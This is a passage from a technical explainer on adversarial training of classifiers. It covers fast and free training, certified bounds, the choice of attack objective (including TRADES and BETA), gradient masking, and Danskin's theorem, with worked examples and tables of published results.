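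The best one-step method in the table stays within about 3 percentage points of PGD-10 at every radius, which is surprisingly close for a search with a tenth of the steps. But Lin tested the parameters from the end of training, which shows collapsing methods at their worst. Someone who monitored robustness with a multi-step attack during training could have kept an earlier, better version.

Pan's remedy builds on this monitoring. After each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped by more than a threshold, the trainer resets the parameters to their running average. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked inputs. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the reset and none with it, and the networks reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard group of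 attacks. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

### The cost of the search

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. The parameter update then takes another forward and backward pass. An update with K search steps therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes, compared with one pair in ordinary training. PGD-10 uses eleven pairs and FGSM uses two.

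Lin's timings match this count closely. PGD-10 should take 11/2 = 5.5 times as long as FGSM, and it took 5.4 times as long. PGD-2 should take 3/2 = 1.5 times as long, and it did. Dividing each method's time by its number of pairs gives about 5.4 seconds per pair per epoch for all three methods, so an ordinary epoch on the same hardware would presumably have taken about that long. The search accounts for ten elevenths of the computation in PGD-10 training, which can be enough to rule out adversarial training for a large network.

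"Fast" adversarial training reduces K to one, usually with a random start, at the risk of collapse. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead makes fuller use of each backward pass. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the input, and free training uses both, while PGD training uses only one each time. *FastAT Benchmark* describes how free training replays each small batch of images several times in a row. Each replay updates the parameters and moves the perturbation one step, so eight replays give eight parameter updates and eight perturbation steps for eight forward and backward passes. If the trainer then goes through the data an eighth as many times, the total computation is the same as for training without adversarial examples.

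*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes free training as an attempt to imitate PGD's iterations with a single backward pass. The imitation is imperfect because the parameters change between search steps, so each step improves an attack on a slightly outdated network. In Lin's comparison, free training reached 43.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 33.1% at 12/255, but fell to zero at 16/255. It took 43.8 seconds per epoch, but this figure is unfair to the method because Lin trained it for as many epochs as the others, which removed its main time saving.

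### A ceiling instead of a floor

Certified training, which includes Wong and Kolter's method, minimises an upper bound on the worst loss instead of the lower bound that an attack finds. The upper bound usually comes from interval bound propagation. This method starts with the range of each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. It then subtracts the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the true class. The actual margin over that rival cannot be smaller than this difference.

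The one-feature network shows why this bound is loose. Its margin is the sum of 0.3 + d, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and −8 max(0, d − 0.1), which lies between −0.8 and 0. Adding the two lowest values gives −0.7, but the real minimum is −0.3, because the first term is lowest at d = −0.2 and the second at d = 0.2. FGSM finds a logistic loss of 0.64, the true maximum is 0.85 and the interval bound is 1.10.

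If the factor is 4 instead of 8, the margin never falls below 0.1, so the input has no adversarial example. The interval bound is still 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the method fails to certify the input. Each further layer can widen the intervals again, and for an ordinary deep network the final bound is usually too loose to be useful. To get a useful bound, the network has to be trained to keep the intervals narrow, which lowers its accuracy.

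*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training on interval bounds alone on CIFAR-10 gives 67.5% clean accuracy at a radius of 2/255, and a verifier can prove 56.0% of test images robust. At 8/255 the figures are 48.5% and 35.3%. Tighter bounds, such as those from Wong and Kolter's convex sets, have consistently done worse than interval bounds as training objectives. One suggested reason is that a tighter bound is a less continuous function of the parameters and so harder to minimise.

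The strongest recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network with PGD. They then train a "student" network, which receives attacked images, to match the teacher's class probabilities for the clean images, and add the interval loss with a small weight. The combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes from a verifier that checks each test image after training and, when its first bound is too loose, can split the problem into cases. The student had 79.2% clean accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.7% and 35.8% at 8/255. An older method with a specially constrained architecture still does better at 8/255, with 40.4% certified accuracy.

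At 2/255, the teacher classified 72.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack and the student 68.4%. The student's certified accuracy was 65.1%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between 65.1% and 68.4%. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not finish a proof for any of the ten images they tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore be anything up to 72.4%. PGD training may well have made the teacher more robust than the student, but nobody can currently prove it. Exact verification is NP-hard, so faster computers alone are unlikely to settle the question for large networks.

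### Sampling damaging changes

A third way to handle the inner maximum, introduced in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021), replaces the maximum over individual changes with a maximum over probability distributions of changes. For each image, the adversary chooses a distribution λ over S, and the training loss is the average of L(f(x + d), y) with d drawn from λ. The maximum loss stays the same, because λ can concentrate as tightly as needed around the worst changes. The problem becomes mathematically simpler because the average loss is a linear function of λ, even though the loss may be a very irregular function of d.

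Under mild conditions, Robey and colleagues derive the form of the best distribution:

λ(d) = max(0, L(f(x + d), y) − μ) / γ

Here μ is a threshold and γ scales the total probability to 1. Changes with a loss below the threshold get zero probability, and the rest get probability in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. Suppose an attacker of the cat photograph has only three options: no change, d₁ and d₂, with losses of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.86. With μ = 0, their probabilities are 24%, 28% and 48%, and the average loss is 0.66. With μ = 0.45, they are 0%, 11% and 89%, and the average is 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.86. A uniform distribution, which amounts to adding random noise, would give an average of only 0.60.

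Robey and colleagues draw samples with Langevin Monte Carlo, which takes gradient steps like PGD but adds random noise. The noise spreads the samples over the damaging region instead of letting them all settle at local maxima, and without it the method reduces to PGD. Each step takes about as much computation as a PGD step. A finite number of noisy steps only approximates the ideal distribution, so the procedure provides no certificate.

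On CIFAR-10, their network reached over 85% clean accuracy and over 50% accuracy under attack. But their method also requires the average clean loss to stay below a chosen limit, a constraint meant to protect clean accuracy, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the sampling.

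## Which score the attack should target

PGD can be used to increase any differentiable function of the scores, so the attacker has to choose one. As with the linear classifier, the choice barely matters with two classes. With three or more, the permitted input change that produces the largest loss may leave the decision correct even though another would cause an error.

### A high loss with a correct decision

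Take the cat photograph again, with two permitted changes, A and B, and invented probabilities for the three classes.

| Change | cat | fox | dog | cross-entropy | decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.916 | cat |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.799 | fox |

A search that maximises cross-entropy returns A and misses the error at B. More steps or random starts would not help, because A has the larger loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of cat, which is lower at A. But the classifier makes an error only when another class becomes more probable than cat, and at A the lost probability is split between two classes, so neither does.

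If the true class has the highest of K probabilities, that probability is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy loss is at most ln K. The classifier must therefore be wrong if the loss is above ln K. It must be right if the loss is below ln 2, because the true class then has a probability above 1/2. Between ln 2 and ln K, it could be either right or wrong. That range is 0.69 to 1.10 for three classes and 0.69 to 2.30 for ten.

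*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even with a linear classifier, maximizing cross-entropy can miss an attack that changes the decision. The example classifier has two input features and three class scores, −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may make any change d of Euclidean length up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest at d = (0, 0.8), which lowers the true class's score as far as possible. The scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still chooses the first class. Attacking the gap between the first and third classes instead gives d = (0.57, 0.57). The scores are then 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the third class wins, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the failed attack. Changing x₁ raises one wrong class's score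 by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so it adds little to the cross-entropy.

### The candidates

Write x′ for x + d, and p_k for the probability of class k. The main objectives that an attack can maximise are:

- **Cross-entropy:** L(f(x′), y), the usual training loss.
- **Margin loss:** max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′) − f_y(x′). This is minus the margin, so it is positive exactly when the decision is wrong. Carlini and Wagner made it popular with an attack they published in 2017. Their version has a cut-off, so that the search stops pushing once the wrong class leads by a chosen amount.
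- **Difference of logits ratio (DLR):** the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores at x′. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 so that multiplying all the scores by a constant would leave the objective unchanged.
- **Targeted margin:** f_k(x′) − f_y(x′) for one chosen rival k. The attacker runs a separate search for each of the K − 1 rivals and keeps the best result.
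- **Divergence from the clean output:** sum over k of p_k(x) ln(p_k(x) / p_k(x′)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. It doesn't involve the label.

For the cat photograph, whose clean probabilities were 0.65, 0.29 and 0.05, the objectives rank the two changes as follows.

| Objective | change A | change B | larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.80 | A |
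| Margin loss | −0.29 | 0.11 | B |
| DLR | −1.00 | 0.05 | B |
| Targeted at fox | −0.29 | 0.11 | B |
| Targeted at dog | −0.29 | −2.20 | A |
| Divergence from the clean output | 0.22 | 0.09 | A |

The margin loss has its maximum in the right place by definition, but a gradient search may not reach it. Suppose a single feature can change by any d between −1 and 1, and the cat leads the fox by 1 − 0.8d and the dog by 2 + 2.5d. At d = 0 the fox is the closest rival, so a search that starts there and uses the margin loss moves towards d = 1. The cat still leads the fox by 0.2 at that point, and the attack fails. A search targeted at the dog goes to d = −1 and succeeds, with the dog ahead by 0.5. Cross-entropy also succeeds, because its gradient takes both rivals into account and the dog's score changes fast enough to outweigh the fox's being closer. So the "wrong" objective can be easier to maximize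 with a gradient search, and this matters again in training.

### TRADES: an attack without a label

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at the divergence by splitting the error rate under attack into two parts. With two classes and a single score, an input counts as a robust error if y f(x + d) ≤ 0 for some d in S. Either the classifier already gets x wrong, or it gets x right and some permitted change carries the input to the decision boundary or across it. No input belongs to both groups, and making no change is always permitted, so

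robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the second group, f(x) has the same sign as y. An input has therefore reached the boundary or crossed it when f(x) f(x + d) ≤ 0, a condition without the label. Zhang and colleagues then replace both error counts with a surrogate φ, such as the hinge loss, that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative:

min over θ of the average of [ φ(y f(x)) + max over d in S of φ(f(x) f(x + d) / λ) ]

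They call the resulting method TRADES. The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the data. For more than two classes, the objective becomes

min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β max over d in S of D(p(x), p(x + d)) ]

where D is the divergence and β = 1/λ sets the weight on robustness. (Zhang and colleagues write the second term as a cross-entropy between the two outputs, which differs from the divergence by an amount that doesn't depend on d.)

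The inner search uses PGD steps, but it can't start at d = 0, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues start from a tiny random change instead. The search doesn't use labels, so unlabelled images can contribute to the second term. But if the network already misclassifies an image, training on this term tends to keep the wrong answer stable. For this reason, a later variant called MART treats misclassified images differently.

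Zhang and colleagues prove that no bound on the robust error can be tighter than theirs and still hold for every data distribution. Their bound is therefore almost exact for some distribution, but it may be loose for others. They tested it on a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s, where the bound exceeded the measured error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, a difference they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the measured error.

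"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width ε, the largest permitted change. The label alternates from stripe to stripe. The best classifier for clean inputs has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% of each. A small β, the weight on the robustness term, leads to the first classifier and a large β to the second. However, a permitted change can alter the true label in this example, and the min-max formulation assumes it cannot.

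On CIFAR-10 with a small network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under the same attack, while Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network reached 47.0%.

Most of that ten-point lead disappeared when Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained the same architecture with both methods, kept the parameters from each run that did best on held-out images, and used stronger attacks (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, 2020). TRADES then had 51.9% robust accuracy and PGD training 50.8%. PGD training at a radius of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 reached 51.8%, with slightly higher clean accuracy than TRADES. The remaining advantage of TRADES may therefore be mostly a different balance between robust and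 clean accuracy.

### Giving the attacker and the defender different objectives

Robey and colleagues argue that the usual formula is wrong to give both players the same surrogate. The quantity that matters is the error count, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on it. Minimising this bound makes sense for the defender because it forces the error down too. But an attacker who maximises the bound may raise it without raising the error, as with change A.

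The margin loss does not have this problem. If its maximum over S is positive, the change that attains it is an adversarial example. If the maximum is negative, no adversarial example exists. Maximising the margin loss exactly therefore also maximises the error count, for any classifier, and unlike the error count it has a useful gradient. This gives a problem on two levels:

min over θ of the average of L(f(x + d\*), y)

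where d\* maximises, over d in S, the largest f_k(x + d) − f_y(x + d) among the rivals k ≠ y

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here the attacker maximises one function and the defender minimises another, so the game is not zero-sum.

Robey and colleagues go on to say that the usual surrogate formulation "voids all guarantees" on robustness. That is too strong for cross-entropy, because a wrong decision always costs at least ln 2. For each input,

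ln 2 × (1 if an adversarial example exists, otherwise 0) ≤ L(f(x + d\*), y) ≤ max over d in S of L(f(x + d), y)

Both training objectives are therefore upper bounds on the robust error rate, and the new one is tighter. In the cat example it is 0.80 instead of 0.92. In practice, training deep networks falls well short of bringing the worst loss below ln 2 on every image, and it may then use its updates on changes like A. The argument also assumes that both searches find the true maximum, which they don't do reliably for deep networks.

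### The BETA attack and its results

The algorithm that Robey and colleagues derive is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For one image it works as follows:

1. For each rival class k, pick a random starting change d_k in the perturbation set.
2. Take T gradient steps that raise f_k(x + d_k) − f_y(x + d_k), projecting back onto the set after each one.
3. Return whichever d_k has the largest final value.

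The steps can come from any standard optimiser. BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) runs this attack, computes the cross-entropy on the changed image and updates the parameters.

BETA needs a separate search for each rival class. On CIFAR-10, ten steps for each of nine rivals, plus the weight update, take 91 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for PGD-10. With a hundred classes, it takes 991. Running the searches in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce computation. BETA also discards the results of all but the most successful search. Robey and colleagues propose a smoothed version that trains on the results of every search, giving more weight to the more successful ones.

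Their main claim for BETA-AT concerns robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the network still improves on the training images. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-40, BETA and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. "Best" below refers to the parameters with the best results on held-out images, and "last" to the final parameters. The last two columns show the lowest accuracy under the five attacks, because any one attack can only overestimate robustness.

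| Training | clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | lowest of five, best | lowest of five, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| MART | 78.8 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.0 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

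BETA-AT hardly declines, while the other methods lose two to four points by the lowest-of-five measure. The size of the decline depends on the attack. Measured by APGD alone, PGD training lost only 1.7 points. The last PGD-trained network scored 42.6% under APGD and 39.9% under PGD-10, which is odd because APGD should be the stronger attack.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of attacking the wrong surrogate, but they base this on one architecture and one dataset. BETA-AT also differs from PGD training in both its objective and its amount of search. Gowal and colleagues found that using more than ten PGD steps brought no significant improvement, but they always kept the best parameters, so their result doesn't show whether extra search prevents the later decline. A fair test would give PGD as many passes as BETA-AT. Mianjy and Arora, whom Robey and colleagues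 cite, gave the attacker a modified cross-entropy and reported better robustness. Their analysis doesn't test this explanation because it deals with two classes, where the problem of change A cannot arise. BETA-AT's practical gain is modest, because keeping the best parameters from ordinary PGD training gives 43.6%, within a point of ten-step BETA-AT, for about an eighth of the computation.

BETA does better as a test of finished networks. On nine of the strongest networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a single run of 30 steps gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time. However, an existing attack, APGD with one target per class, did equally well or slightly better on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The benefit therefore seems to come from attacking each rival class separately, regardless of the optimiser.

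### When the scale of the scores hides errors

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no decision, so it cannot make a classifier more robust. It can still stop an attack from finding errors. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

sum over k ≠ y of p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_y)

so every term carries a rival's probability as a factor. In the original cat photograph, the cat leads the fox by 0.8. If someone multiplies the scores by 200, the lead becomes 160 and the fox's probability falls to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. Researchers call such a gradient saturated. The margin loss avoids the problem because its gradient has no probability in it, and the DLR loss doesn't change at all when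 the scores are rescaled.

A smaller rescaling can help the attack. If the scores produced by changes A and B double, the cross-entropies become 0.75 and 0.81, and the search selects B. Larger scores give the closest rival more weight in the sum, which brings cross-entropy nearer to the margin loss, whereas smaller scores spread the weight across all the rivals and make the mismatch worse.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same kind of illusion in text classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Raina and colleagues made a classifier of film reviews extremely over- or underconfident by dividing its scores by a constant, the "temperature", and then ran standard attacks that swap words or alter characters. An attacker can counter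 the miscalibration by finding a better temperature, attacking a copy of the classifier rescaled with it, and using the resulting texts on the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | 89.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, attack on calibrated copy | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
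| Underconfident | 89.0 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, attack on copy with tuned temperature | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The classifier labels any given text the same way in each of the first five rows, so its robustness can't really have tripled. TextFooler and PWWS, which don't use gradients, choose edits by how much each one changes the predicted probability. When that probability is always close to 100%, the differences are too small to guide the search.

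A developer can also cause this by accident. Raina and colleagues tested an adversarial training method that normalises gradients, and found that it made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Its accuracy under PWWS was 61.1%, but fell to 23.1% when the attack used a calibrated copy. Training the ordinary classifier at a temperature of 200 did make it more robust, because it forces the classifier to push the scores of different classes further apart. Its accuracy under PWWS, measured after calibration, rose from 21.4% to 31.5%.

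Gradient masking can also occur in methods that were not designed to cause it. Gowal and colleagues report that a large network trained with MART and extra data had 71.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 60.6% under their stronger attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found gradient masking in TRADES under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. According to Talluri, they diagnosed it with the first-order stationarity condition, which measures how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation set if its gradient stayed constant. They also found that adding Gaussian noise during training reduced the problem. So a TRADES network that resists PGD may be less robust than it looks, depending on settings that a user might choose for unrelated reasons.

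The margin loss also has a weakness. It is the difference between two scores, and if one score has a much larger gradient than the other, that gradient largely determines the direction of the search. Talluri calls this "imbalanced gradients" and mentions an attack, Margin Decomposition, that handles the two scores separately at first. Talluri says it beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

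Since each objective fails on some networks, a careful test uses several. AutoAttack combines APGD on cross-entropy, APGD targeting each rival class separately, a search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than first published in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

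### Which objective works best in training

The best objective for testing a network need not be the best one for training it. Gowal and colleagues compared three inner objectives, each with two outer losses: cross-entropy on the attacked image, as in standard adversarial training, and the TRADES loss. They used the same architecture for every network and trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 with ten search steps. They then tested the networks with a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss and with a stronger combination of attacks on cross-entropy, DLR and targeted margins.

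| Outer loss | Inner objective | clean | weaker test | stronger test | stronger test, with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | cross-entropy | 84.9 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| Standard | divergence | 88.2 | 50.7 | 48.5 | 56.9 |
| Standard | margin | 85.1 | 54.7 | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.0 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 59.0 |
| TRADES | divergence | 82.7 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 59.5 |
| TRADES | margin | 81.6 | 54.5 | 51.3 | 57.8 |

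With the standard outer loss, training against the margin loss gave the best result on the weaker test but was two points worse than cross-entropy on the stronger one. Gowal and colleagues interpreted the six-point drop between the tests as a sign of gradient masking. The TRADES outer loss reduced the effect. With TRADES, the best inner objective was cross-entropy without extra data and the divergence with extra data, so searching with the divergence, which needs no labels, is useful more for convenience than for robustness.

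These 2020 results seem to contradict the later argument that the attacker should maximise the margin loss, but the search methods differ. Gowal and colleagues ran one search on the largest of the rival gaps, which can follow the gap for the nearest rival and miss another rival that it could raise above the correct class, like the dog in the one-feature example. BETA runs a full search for every rival. In the results of Robey and colleagues, ten-step BETA-AT shows little sign of masking, with 45.7% accuracy under PGD-10 and 44.3% under APGD. The 20-step version has a larger gap, 50.0% against 45.3%, but TRADES has a similar one in the same experiment. The most likely explanation is that the margin loss is the right target when the attacker can run a separate search for each class, and that cross-entropy is the safer choice for a single short search.

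## The outer minimisation: how the update makes the score robust

The outer step must change the parameters so that inputs like those the inner search finds do less damage. This step is easy to program, because the trainer treats the attacked image as a training image. It is harder to show that the robust loss falls as a result. A theorem from 1966 proves this when each input has a single worst change, but Mądry and colleagues' argument for the general case contains a mistake.

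### One training step

In each step, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw a small batch of images with their labels.
2. Run the inner search on each image with the parameters θ fixed, which gives a change d.
3. Treat x + d as an ordinary image with label y, and compute the gradient of L(f(x + d), y) with respect to θ. Here d counts as a constant, so the trainer does not differentiate through the search.
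4. Average these gradients over the batch and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
5. Throw the changes away. The next batch gets a new search against the new parameters.

With cross-entropy, the gradient for one image has the same form as before, except that the derivatives are now with respect to the parameters:

sum over k ≠ y of p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_y)

For the cat photograph changed by d₂, the classifier gives the fox a probability of 0.52 and the dog 0.06, so the step mostly raises the cat's score relative to the fox's on that image. On the untouched photograph the fox's probability is only 0.29, so the same push would be about half as strong.

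We can check the method on the linear example, which had one strong feature of 1.0y, twenty weak features of 0.1y and a limit of 0.2 on each change. While all the weights are positive, the search moves the strong feature to 0.8y and each weak one to −0.1y. If the trainer holds these values fixed, the derivative of the margin is 0.8 with respect to the strong weight and −0.1 with respect to each weak weight. Substituting the formula for the worst change and then differentiating gave the same numbers.

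### Danskin's theorem

The agreement is a little surprising, since the worst change depends on the parameters. When θ moves, the worst d may move too, and step 3 ignores this. Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which ignoring it is harmless. Write L(θ, d) for the loss on one image with parameters θ and change d, and φ(θ) for its maximum over d in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and d. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

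φ′(θ; h) = max over the worst changes d\* of h · ∇L(θ, d\*)

where the gradient is with respect to θ. If there is only one worst change, the maximum has only one candidate, and the formula reduces to

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, d\*)

The gradient with respect to θ at the attacked input is the gradient of the robust loss, so a small enough step against it lowers the robust loss unless the gradient is zero. This holds because d\* already maximises the loss. If a small change in θ shifts d\* slightly, that shift adds a negligible amount to the loss compared with the direct effect of changing θ.

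Two of the theorem's conditions fail for ordinary networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. First, the loss is not differentiable everywhere, because a ReLU has a kink where it switches on. They argue that these kinks take up no volume in parameter space, so training will practically never land on one. Second, PGD finds local maxima instead of the true one. They reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of changes, so the step lowers the worst loss within that set. That is correct, but the loss may rise in the rest of S, which also matters.

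They also had experimental evidence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on the adversarial examples that PGD found fell steadily throughout training.

### When several changes tie for the worst

Suppose a model has two parameters, and an attacker can either darken or speckle the picture. Both changes currently give a loss of 1.0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is (1, 2) for the darkened picture and (1, −2) for the speckled one. If the search returns the darkened picture, the trainer moves the parameters along −(1, 2). The loss on the darkened picture then falls at a rate of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the loss on the speckled picture rises at a rate of −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises as well.

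Moving along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses at a rate of 1. The table shows the losses for particular step sizes, assuming that both stay linear in the parameters.

| Parameters | darkened | speckled | robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| after a step of 0.1 along −(1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| after a further step of 0.1 along −(1, −2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| start, then a step of 0.2 along (−1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

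Mądry and colleagues claimed that this could not happen. In a corollary to Danskin's theorem, they stated that if the gradient at any worst change is not zero, the robust loss falls along the negative of that gradient. In their proof, they take h to be the gradient and correctly show that the robust loss rises along h. They then conclude that it must fall along −h. This would follow for a smooth function, but φ has a kink wherever worst changes tie, and at a kink the slope in one direction doesn't determine the slope in the opposite direction. In the example, the robust loss rises at a rate of 5 along (1, 2) and 3 along −(1, 2).

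*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary that holds for any learning rate, so smaller steps don't help. Lecture slides by one of the paper's co-authors, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023), give a simpler one. It has a single parameter θ and a loss θd, where d may be anything from −1 to 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every d is a worst change, and d = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in either direction increases |θ|. This refutes the corollary, but it is a milder case because θ = 0 is already the best value and no direction leads downhill. The darkened and speckled pictures are more worrying because a good direction exists and the trainer misses it.

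Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If the losses are 1.00 for the darkened picture and 0.99 for the speckled one, the worst change is unique and Danskin's theorem applies. The step along −(1, 2) then lowers the robust loss, but only if its size is below about 0.003. A step of 0.1 raises it to 1.29.

Near-ties between maxima also seem to be common. The 100,000 restarts of PGD had already found many separate maxima with almost the same loss, and Cevher presented similar measurements in a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues.

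### A direction that lowers every tied loss

Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As Raina and colleagues explain it, the trainer collects several adversarial examples, computes the parameter gradient at each and looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Moving against this average lowers the loss at every example in the collection, at the fastest rate that a step of given length can guarantee for all of them. For the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), the shortest average is (1, 0), with equal weights, so the step goes along (−1, 0). In Cevher's example, the gradients run from −1 to 1 and the shortest average is zero, which correctly indicates that there is no descent direction.

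The guarantee covers only the examples the trainer has collected, while the set of worst changes may be infinite. Collecting more examples takes more computation. With ten adversarial examples per image, each from a ten-step search, an update would need about 110 pairs of forward and backward passes, instead of 11 with one.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that DDi training was more stable. However, these networks used smooth units instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over the current batch. For networks with both ReLUs and batch normalisation, which is what most people train, ordinary PGD training did better. Latorre and colleagues admit this and say that current theory cannot explain it.

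Batch normalisation is part of the difficulty because it makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so each image no longer has a worst change of its own. ReLUs break the smoothness that Danskin's theorem assumes. Most trainers also use momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update, so the parameters don't move along any single computed direction. Cevher's talk includes an experiment that adds batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum back to the smooth networks. In his lecture slides, he concedes that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

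The table suggests one possible reason for this. After the bad step, the speckled picture is clearly the worst, so the next search returns it and the next update corrects the mistake. The sideways movements of the two steps cancel, and the result is the same as for two steps in the right direction. More generally, when the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any worst change is a subgradient of the robust loss, which is the slope of a straight line that touches the robust loss and never rises above it. Methods that follow subgradients with suitably shrinking steps reach the minimum even though some steps go uphill. This proof does not carry over to deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters. Still, the convex result fits what Mądry and colleagues saw, and it suggests that their method was sounder than their corollary. The error in the corollary matters more to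 someone who wants a proof of progress at each step than to someone who watches the loss over thousands of steps.

### When the search returns the wrong change

So far, every gradient has come from a true worst change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when it doesn't. The network in its example has one parameter θ and outputs max(θx, 0). The only training input is x = 0, with a target of 0, and the loss is the squared error. The attacker may move x anywhere between −1 and 1.

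At θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, with a loss of 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 2, and a descent step would move θ towards zero, where the robust loss vanishes. But a search that starts at the clean input x = 0 stays there because the slope is zero. The loss and the parameter gradient are both 0 at that point, so training makes no update and reports a loss of 0 while the robust loss remains 1.

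As in the earlier ReLU example, a random start helps. Here it succeeds from any positive x, which is half of the time, so training would eventually make progress. A search that stops early can also still be useful. At x = 0.5 the gradient points in the right direction but is a quarter of the right size, 0.5 instead of 2. The harm depends on which wrong change the search returns, as it did in catastrophic overfitting.

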